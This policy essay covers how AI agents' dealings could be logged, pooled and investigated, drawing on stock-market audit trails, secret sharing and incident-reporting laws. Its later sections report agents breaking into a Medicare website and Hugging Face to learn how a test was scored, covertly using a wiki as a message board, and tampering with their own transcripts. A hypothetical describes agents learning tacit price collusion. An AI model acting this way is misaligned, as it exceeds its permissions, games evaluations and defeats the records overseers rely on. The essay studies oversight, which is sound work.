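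Brokers and exchanges report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out. The database covers US-listed shares and options, as well as shares that trade outside exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls its way of linking these reports a "daisy chain". In a simplified example, an investor's order to buy 1,000 shares passes through two brokers:

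1. Broker 1 records the order as number 417 and sends it to Broker 2 with the reference R5.
2. Broker 2 reports that R5 has arrived, records it as number 88 and sends it to an exchange with the reference T9.
3. The exchange reports that T9 has arrived and that it has carried out the order.
4. The database matches the references and gives all the reports one shared order number.

The four firms in the power cut had no such shared references. The sender and the receiver both report each transfer, so a mismatch between their reports also reveals mistakes. The firms' clocks have to agree too. A new SEC proposal would require most firms to keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of official US time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

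Linked records can reveal trading that no single broker could see in full. The SEC has special rules for large traders, such as anyone who trades $20 million of listed securities in a day. A trader who buys $12 million through each of two brokers is over the threshold, but each broker sees only $12 million. An industry group has told the SEC that the agency could find such traders by adding up each customer's orders in the database.

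Linking the records takes several days. Firms report each day's orders by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators can see the raw data a day after that. Firms have until the third day to correct errors, and regulators receive the corrected, linked records by the sixth. This is a great improvement on 2010, but investigators would still need time to work out what the records mean. They would also need records from elsewhere, because the database does not include futures trading, where the Flash Crash began.

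### What the database costs and leaves out

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was more than $248 million, partly because the plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but 154 trillion events arrived in 2024. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. At the 2024 volume, that is roughly $1 per million events, excluding what firms spend on preparing their reports.

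Some of the savings come from collecting and keeping less data. The exchanges may now delete data after three years. In January 2026 the SEC also stopped requiring reports of electronic replies to requests for quotes when the firm quoting a price must take a further step before a trade can happen. It decided that the information was not worth the cost of collecting, because regulators would still see any resulting order that led to a trade.

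An equivalent exemption would seriously limit what the regulator could learn about the server purchase. The regulator would see supplier B's winning offer but might not see the offers from A and C, which an investigator would need to find out whether the suppliers had coordinated their bids.

The database originally held personal data as well. The exchanges' plan required Social Security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth, but the SEC removed these requirements in stages between 2020 and January 2026. Regulators can still recognise the same customer at different brokers. A broker converts the customer's Social Security number into a code, and a separate, secure system converts that code into another. The same number always produces the same final code, so regulators can link a customer's orders without the database ever holding the number. This works less well for foreign customers,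 who may give different brokers different identity documents and end up with several codes.

A regulator now has to ask the broker for a customer's name, usually through electronic blue sheets, and the broker has ten business days to answer. One commenter warned the SEC that a single answer could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. So some of the risk remains in these answers, even though personal data was taken out of the central database.

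The exchanges and the SEC's critics have also fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal court invalidated the funding plan but put its ruling on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and pay for it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. FTF News reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said in August that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027.

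### Derivatives and company codes

Regulators faced a similar problem with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Before 2008 most of these were private deals between two firms. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators could not quickly find out who had contracts with it or how much they stood to lose. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that firms should report such contracts to central databases called trade repositories.

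The European Union required both parties to report each contract, but in the early years many of the paired reports didn't match because the two firms had used different reference numbers or filled in the fields differently. The reports were also spread across several repositories.

Company names also caused trouble, because one firm might appear under several spellings and two firms might share a name. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide. A public register lists each entity's official name and address and, in many cases, its parent company.

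A legal entity identifier (LEI) would let a regulator recognise supplier B in the records of several marketplaces, even if each recorded B under a different name. It would not show which of B's agents had acted, so the regulator would also need an agent identifier. LEIs are less useful for consumers' agents because most private individuals don't have one.

### Why agents are harder than trades

An order for shares has standard parts: the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price. But an agent selling servers might write, "We could probably do $17,500 if you take delivery in March and consider us for your next order." One firm might record this as an offer of $17,500, and another as no offer.

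Ordinary language is a problem even for the stock market's database. Some traders still call out orders and quotes on exchange floors, and the SEC has postponed the reporting of this activity until July 2030. An AI model could convert agents' messages into standard fields, but it would make mistakes, as one did with much simpler descriptions in the census of agents' tools.

The other big difference is legal. Orders for US-listed shares normally pass through a licensed broker or an exchange, and the SEC can require both to keep records and hand them over. Nobody needs a licence to run an agent that buys servers, books a lorry or switches a household's energy supplier, and in open environments the two sides may deal without a marketplace. Agents also work in many sectors with different regulators, and the Flash Crash showed how much trouble the boundary between just two regulators can cause.

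A pool of agents' records would therefore be easiest to start in one sector, with a short record of each message. Each record might contain a reference for the deal, a code for each company and agent, the time, the price, and whether the message was an offer, a refusal or an acceptance. Each firm could keep the full text, with a hash to show that nobody had changed it later. An investigator could use the short records to find a suspicious pattern and then ask for the messages behind it, but would miss patterns that appear only in the text, such as suppliers' agents all hinting that a shortage was coming.

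### A trusted intermediary

Firms that won't give their records to a regulator or a competitor may agree to give them to an independent body. For the three employers, it could work like this:

1. The employers agree on a secret key and use it to turn each applicant's name and date of birth into a code.
2. Each employer sends the intermediary a list of codes for the people it rejected.
3. The intermediary counts the codes that appear on all three lists.
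4. It publishes the count and deletes the lists.

The intermediary learns the applicants' names only if an employer gives it the key. But if an applicant's name is spelled differently in two applications, such as "Kate" for one employer and "Katherine" for another, she gets two codes, and the count will be too low.

Since the 1970s, US pilots have sent confidential safety reports to an intermediary, NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the programme but usually does not receive the original reports. Pilots might report far less if it received them.

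The firms still have to trust an intermediary to hold the records for a time. It could handle them carelessly or read them out of curiosity, or a court could order it to hand them over.

### Computing a total without revealing its parts

Secret sharing lets firms combine their records without anyone holding all of them. Suppose suppliers A, B and C want to know how many times in total their agents exceeded their authority last year. Their separate counts are 12, 7 and 20, but none wants to reveal its own.

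The suppliers do the arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each supplier splits its number into three shares. Supplier A, whose number is 12, picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 45 and 83. It then chooses 84 as the third share, because 45 + 83 + 84 = 212, and the last two digits of 212 are 12. It keeps the first share, sends the second to B and the third to C. The other two suppliers do the same with their numbers.

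| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 12 incidents | 45 | 83 | 84 | 212 | 12 |
| B's 7 incidents | 31 | 52 | 24 | 107 | 7 |
| C's 20 incidents | 72 | 21 | 27 | 120 | 20 |
| Column total, last two digits | 48 | 56 | 35 | 139 | 39 |

Each supplier adds up the shares it holds and announces only the last two digits of the result. A announces 48, B announces 56 and C announces 35. These add up to 139, and the last two digits give the total number of incidents, 39.

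B cannot infer anything about A's number from the share of 83 it received, because A could have produced an 83 whatever its number was. Once the suppliers announce the total of 39, B can subtract its own 7 and learn that A and C had 32 incidents between them, but not how many each had. If A and B worked together, they could subtract their combined 19 from the total and learn that C had 20. The method therefore protects firms better when many take part. The suppliers also need to choose a modulus larger than any total they might reach, since a true total of 139 would appear as 39 here.

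More complicated versions can compare numbers or match lists. In 2008 Danish sugar-beet farmers used one to trade production contracts. Computers run by different organisations worked out the market price from the farmers' bids, and none of those organisations could read an individual bid.

The method cannot detect a false input. If supplier C enters 2 instead of 20, the total becomes 21 instead of 39. An auditor could check C's number against its logs, but the auditor would then have to see them. The total also leaves out firms that don't take part. If supplier D had 50 incidents but did not take part, the total would still be 39.

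Secret sharing also limits the suppliers to answers to the questions they think to ask. All 39 incidents might have come from one faulty tool that the three suppliers' agents used. An investigator reading the full logs might notice the tool's name recurring. With secret sharing, someone would first have to suspect a common tool and ask for a second calculation, which would work only if the suppliers had recorded which tools their agents used.

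### Monitors and automatic pauses

If a database takes six days to link its records, people can use it to explain a crash but not to stop one. Reid and colleagues warn that the need for human oversight could exceed people's capacity to provide it before they can intervene. This is a reason for pauses that start automatically, before anyone knows the cause.

The Flash Crash offers some evidence that even a short pause can help. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Its price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, but share prices on other venues kept falling a little longer. US exchanges have since adopted common rules that pause trading in a share on every venue if its price moves too far too quickly.

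A monitor for agents could use a few simple counts. In the energy example, suppose about 300 households switch supplier in a normal hour. The marketplace could stop accepting new switches for ten minutes whenever the hourly count passed 3,000.

The rule would need to cover deals in progress. If the server buyer's agent had already booked delivery when a pause stopped it from accepting supplier B's offer, the buyer would have to pay for an empty lorry. The marketplace could avoid some of these costs by letting agents finish deals they had started and blocking only new ones.

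Pauses can also cause harm. A retailer's genuine price cut might attract 3,000 households in an hour and trigger a pause, which would keep other households from saving money. An attacker could flood the market with fake requests to shut it down. If only one marketplace paused, the agents might move to another, as traders moved between venues in 2010. Slow patterns, such as two suppliers' agents raising prices by $6 every two weeks, would never trigger a pause.

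Pausing several marketplaces at once would require authority over all of them. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He also cites Google DeepMind researchers who call the emerging layer of agents' markets a "sandbox economy" and warn that it will arise by accident and spill over into the rest of the economy.

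The trials of 2025 and 2026 described earlier did not test how rival firms would pool their records, because each used one company's records or public data.

### Who should control the pool

A central store of records is an attractive target for theft. The American Securities Association, an industry group, calls the stock market's database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In July the association cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof that holding personal data is a continuing risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). The files came from the agency that would take control of the database, not from the database itself.

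Officials could also misuse the records without any leak. The SEC has asked the public how to stop its own staff or exchange staff from using the database to target someone out of personal, competitive or political hostility. The rules already limit the database to regulatory use, so private litigants cannot search it and exchanges cannot use other firms' data to make money. A store of agents' messages would need at least as much protection.

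Secret sharing makes theft harder, because a thief would have to break into several firms' computers, but it doesn't settle who decides which calculations to run. A body that could order any calculation could count incidents at large firms and then track the customers of a political group.

Baronchelli suggests dividing these powers among institutions, as financial markets do. For agents, one body could hold the records, a second could approve each search and a third could order a pause or a remedy. A thief or a corrupt official would then have less to gain from any one body. But investigations would be slower, and each body could blame the others when something went wrong.

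Shared control has worked poorly in the stock market. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from another industry group, blames the exchanges' joint management for "insular decision making" and large cost overruns. SEC control would make one agency answerable for the database's costs and security, but that agency would also search the database and bring cases against the firms whose orders it contains.

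## Who can demand to see the records

No regulator has the authority over companies' agents that the SEC has over brokers, so outsiders who want the agents' records must use laws written for other purposes. AI laws mostly concern dangerous models and high-risk systems. Authorities can use competition and consumer law to demand records from almost any firm, but only after they have decided to investigate.

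### Europe's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest logging rule. A high-risk AI system must record events automatically while it runs. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, so employers X, Y and Z would have to keep logs of their screening agents. Suppliers A, B and C would not, because selling servers is not on the list.

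Even employers don't have to follow the logging rules yet. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones three sections of the Act, which include the logging rules. These sections will now apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028. The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. That duty is in a different chapter, but it will apply to few systems until the rules on what counts as high-risk take effect.

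ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* notes that developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, despite a common belief that the EU postponed everything. Those with the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a code of practice sets a deadline of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can also demand documents from these developers.

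The public may not hear about a report that a company sends to a regulator. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months. It would not say when the report had arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). People outside the company learned of the episode from independent researchers and the news agency Reuters. Two members of the US Congress had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face intrusion. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

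### American laws and promises

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki episode. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

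A bill in Congress would replace much of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report a critical safety incident confidentially to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having enough information to believe it had occurred. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as such an incident, even if no one is hurt, so it might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers that broke the reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on incident reports and audits for frontier models, and names the California and New York laws among those the bill targets. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies use AI.

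The FRONTIER Act is pending in committee, where the House sent it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, also went to committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

For now, outside audits of American developers depend on promises. On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators access comparable to what employees have. Such promises can produce results sooner than a bill, but auditors who find their access too narrow cannot use the law to demand more.

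| Rule and status | Who must act | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Deadline | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs (postponed) | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Supplying or using such a system | Authorities that ask | Keep logs for at least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk incidents (little practical effect yet) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for the gravest disruptions | Not automatically |
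| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Developers of the most capable models | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days under the code of practice | Not automatically |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
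| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | A safety incident | State financial services department | 72 hours | Through the department's yearly reports |
| Competition or consumer investigation (in force) | Any firm the authority names | The authority's decision to investigate | The authority | Set in each demand | If it brings a case, settles or publishes a study |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | Six AI companies | Their own agreement | Outside auditors | Hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | No legal duty to publish |
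| FRONTIER Act, incidents (pending) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Commerce Department; states that opt in | 72 hours; 24 hours to police if lives are in danger | Anonymised yearly report to Congress from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits (pending) | Large developers | Being a large developer | Auditor; redacted report to federal and state officials | Yearly | Summary and redacted report |

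### Subpoenas and market studies

Competition and consumer authorities can demand records without waiting for a firm to report anything. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires a firm to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has filed a lawsuit. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations.

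The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a study without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it used this power to ask eight companies, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey, about products that set prices using personal data. An authority could send the same questions to every seller in a market and to the marketplace they use.

European authorities have powers particularly suited to dealing with tacit collusion. The European Commission can open an inquiry into a whole sector if "the rigidity of prices" or other circumstances suggest that something is restricting competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can go further and, after a market investigation, order firms to change how they operate even if none of them has broken the law.

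These powers are strong, but authorities use them in few cases. Officials need some reason to choose one market over thousands of others, and firms can challenge a demand they consider too broad. A firm must usually preserve its records once it expects an investigation, but until then it may delete them on its normal schedule.

### Three suppliers with high prices

Suppose suppliers A, B and C each tell their agents only to seek the highest long-run profit. Without exchanging messages, the agents learn to punish price cuts, as the programs in the pricing experiments did. A set of servers that would cost $16,500 in a competitive market then sells for $18,000.

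The EU's rules on logging and on reporting incidents with high-risk systems would not apply even after 2027, because selling servers is not a high-risk use. The developers of the underlying models also have to report serious incidents, but overpaying by $1,500 is not the kind of harm the Act describes. A lawyer might argue that a large enough overcharge is serious harm to property. Even then, the developer could report the overcharge only if it knew about it, and each supplier's use of the model would look normal.

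California's law would not apply to the suppliers, because they have not trained a frontier model. The developers of their models would not have to report the high prices either, because these are not a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act would exclude the suppliers for the same reasons. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving conduct such as a cyberattack or theft. Outside auditors under the White House commitments would examine AI developers, not companies that sell servers.

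Only a competition authority could demand records from all three suppliers, and nothing would oblige it to investigate. It would first have to notice the prices or receive a complaint. An American authority that found no agreement might have nothing to prosecute, but the British authority could still order a remedy.

This supports the claim that AI laws attach duties to firms, models and systems but seldom to exchanges between them. Two parts of the EU's AI Act come close to being exceptions. One requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so it doesn't apply when two agents deal with each other. The other requires a supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that provide its tools and components. It covers a supply chain, not the two sides of a sale, and the Omnibus postponed it too.

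Some laws already cover dealings between companies, so the claim is wrong about law in general. Competition law largely concerns agreements between firms. The Consolidated Audit Trail records orders as they pass between brokers, and the EU requires both parties to report a derivatives contract. Lawmakers wrote these reporting rules for markets they had already decided to watch closely. They could write similar rules for agents' dealings in a particular sector, such as energy retail, without requiring every company to report every purchase.

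### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. It retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs the site, learned of this from OpenAI in September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The minister for government services released them to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

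| What had to happen | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed an address where Services Australia takes public tips about security flaws. In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department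 website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports.

A 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had known enough by 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. But the 72 hours would not have begun during the first 54 days unless OpenAI already had reason to believe that its agent had broken in. A deadline can also discourage a firm from searching its old logs, because it would have to report what it found. A law could prevent this by requiring regular searches as well as prompt reports.

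The report might also have gone to the wrong government. OpenAI would have reported to the US Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, and to a state office under California's law. Neither law requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent broke into. Data-breach laws usually require whoever held the data to notify the people affected, but here that was Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach. Nor could it have demanded OpenAI's logs, since it had no reason to think OpenAI was involved.

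The last nine days had a simpler cause. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for ordinary security tips, and officials treated it as an ordinary tip. A known emergency contact for AI incidents could have shortened this stage without any new power to demand records. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to read far more than a public report would normally contain. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

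OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, as well as the agents' earlier misconduct in training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did after staff let the tests continue, but could not judge whether staff should have let them continue.

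The first visit lasted two days at the end of July. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in their evidence, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these.

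With the extra time, the investigators corrected some basic errors. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned it was part of an agent's name.

They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

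METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The table compares the access METR wanted with the access the investigators got. The account of what METR wanted comes from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that ran nearly all the others |
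| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. On the first page, METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

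### Records that the investigators could not fully trust

Some of the agents had tampered with records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries. The false entries METR found were all small tests and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler changes. Before OpenAI copied the messages from the message board, the agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages significantly, but could not be certain.

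The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so three people could not read them all. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an agent's action was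 malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. Future investigators could reduce this risk by comparing analyses from several developers' models, if the firm under investigation let them bring other models in.

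### Was METR right to accept the terms?

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that its terms made a truly independent inquiry impossible. He compared it to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said METR's access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed.

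METR's account supports part of Krueger's criticism. METR acknowledges that the investigators considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers cannot tell how those decisions changed the report because the earlier drafts are private.

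Some of OpenAI's reasons for secrecy are also open to challenge. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Inspectors in those industries usually have legal authority, but METR could only ask for more data or leave.

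If METR had refused the terms, the public would probably have had to rely on OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 37 pages on the same day that METR and Redwood published 91. OpenAI had also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But METR and Redwood could publish their own conclusions. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a test. METR concluded instead that they seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

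Accepting the terms was therefore reasonable as long as readers treated the report as a study of the agents' behaviour, which is how METR presented it. The terms would be much harder to defend if OpenAI used the report as evidence that its safeguards or management were sound, because the investigators were not allowed to examine either. Singh argues that independent evaluators need permission to examine the company's decisions, and access that continues when the company dislikes their conclusions.

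### Who should investigate next time

Under METR's proposal, AI companies would keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. A narrow first inquiry could give the public the basic facts while a fuller one looked for causes in the model's training. Companies could start this immediately, but they would still choose the investigators and could refuse them access.

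The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside verification organisation. The verifier would be entitled to access unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously at least every six months. It would have to describe any significant limits on its access, so a developer could not secretly narrow the scope of the review.

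Some of METR's difficulties would remain. The bill lets developers impose security and confidentiality rules on verifiers, though only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Developers would also choose which licensed verifier to hire, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client might hesitate to criticise it. The bill tries to limit this by requiring licensed verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and by having Congress's audit office report on their independence each year.

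Critics who compare AI incidents to plane crashes have in mind a different model, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This government agency investigates crashes, and the companies involved don't choose or pay its investigators. It can subpoena records from the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and anyone else who may hold evidence. In closing remarks at a hearing on the crash of UPS Flight 2976, NTSB (2026) said its proceedings are public so that people can see how it investigates and who does the work.

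The companies involved in a crash also supply the investigation with engineers who understand the equipment, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board looks for the cause and doesn't decide who is legally liable. US law bars its final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents could encourage candour, as long as injured people could still get the underlying records.

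A crash investigation is easier in one respect, because the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. An investigator of agents' dealings could have full legal powers and still find that the firms had kept no useful records. An agency would also need a rule for choosing cases, because a small rise in prices across a market may not look like an incident in the obvious way a crash does.

### One firm's records are not enough

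METR and Redwood studied only one company's agents, yet they found that the main set of messages left out some information the agents had exchanged through outside services. The two organizations were not allowed to assess whether the agents had used the board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

An investigator looking into the high server prices, with the same access to supplier A, could read its agent's instructions and reasoning, check how the agent had responded to price changes, and rerun it against simulated rivals. But, as in the memory-module example, she would need B's records to tell whether B was matching A's prices or passing on higher costs.

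If all three suppliers rented the same model and its developer kept the text, one company would hold much of the evidence. But a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could not search customers' pricing conversations, because the bill entitles it only to information it reasonably needs to assess catastrophic risks.

A competition authority is therefore the existing body best placed to reconstruct the exchange, because it could send the same demand to all three suppliers and the marketplace. It would need to do so before the logs were deleted. Suppose prices began to rise in January and the authority sent its demands on 1 November. If the suppliers deleted their agents' logs after 30 days, it would receive only October's. Even if the EU's six-month rule covered pricing agents, firms that kept logs for only the minimum period would have none from before May, so the authority would not see how the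 agents first learned to keep prices high.
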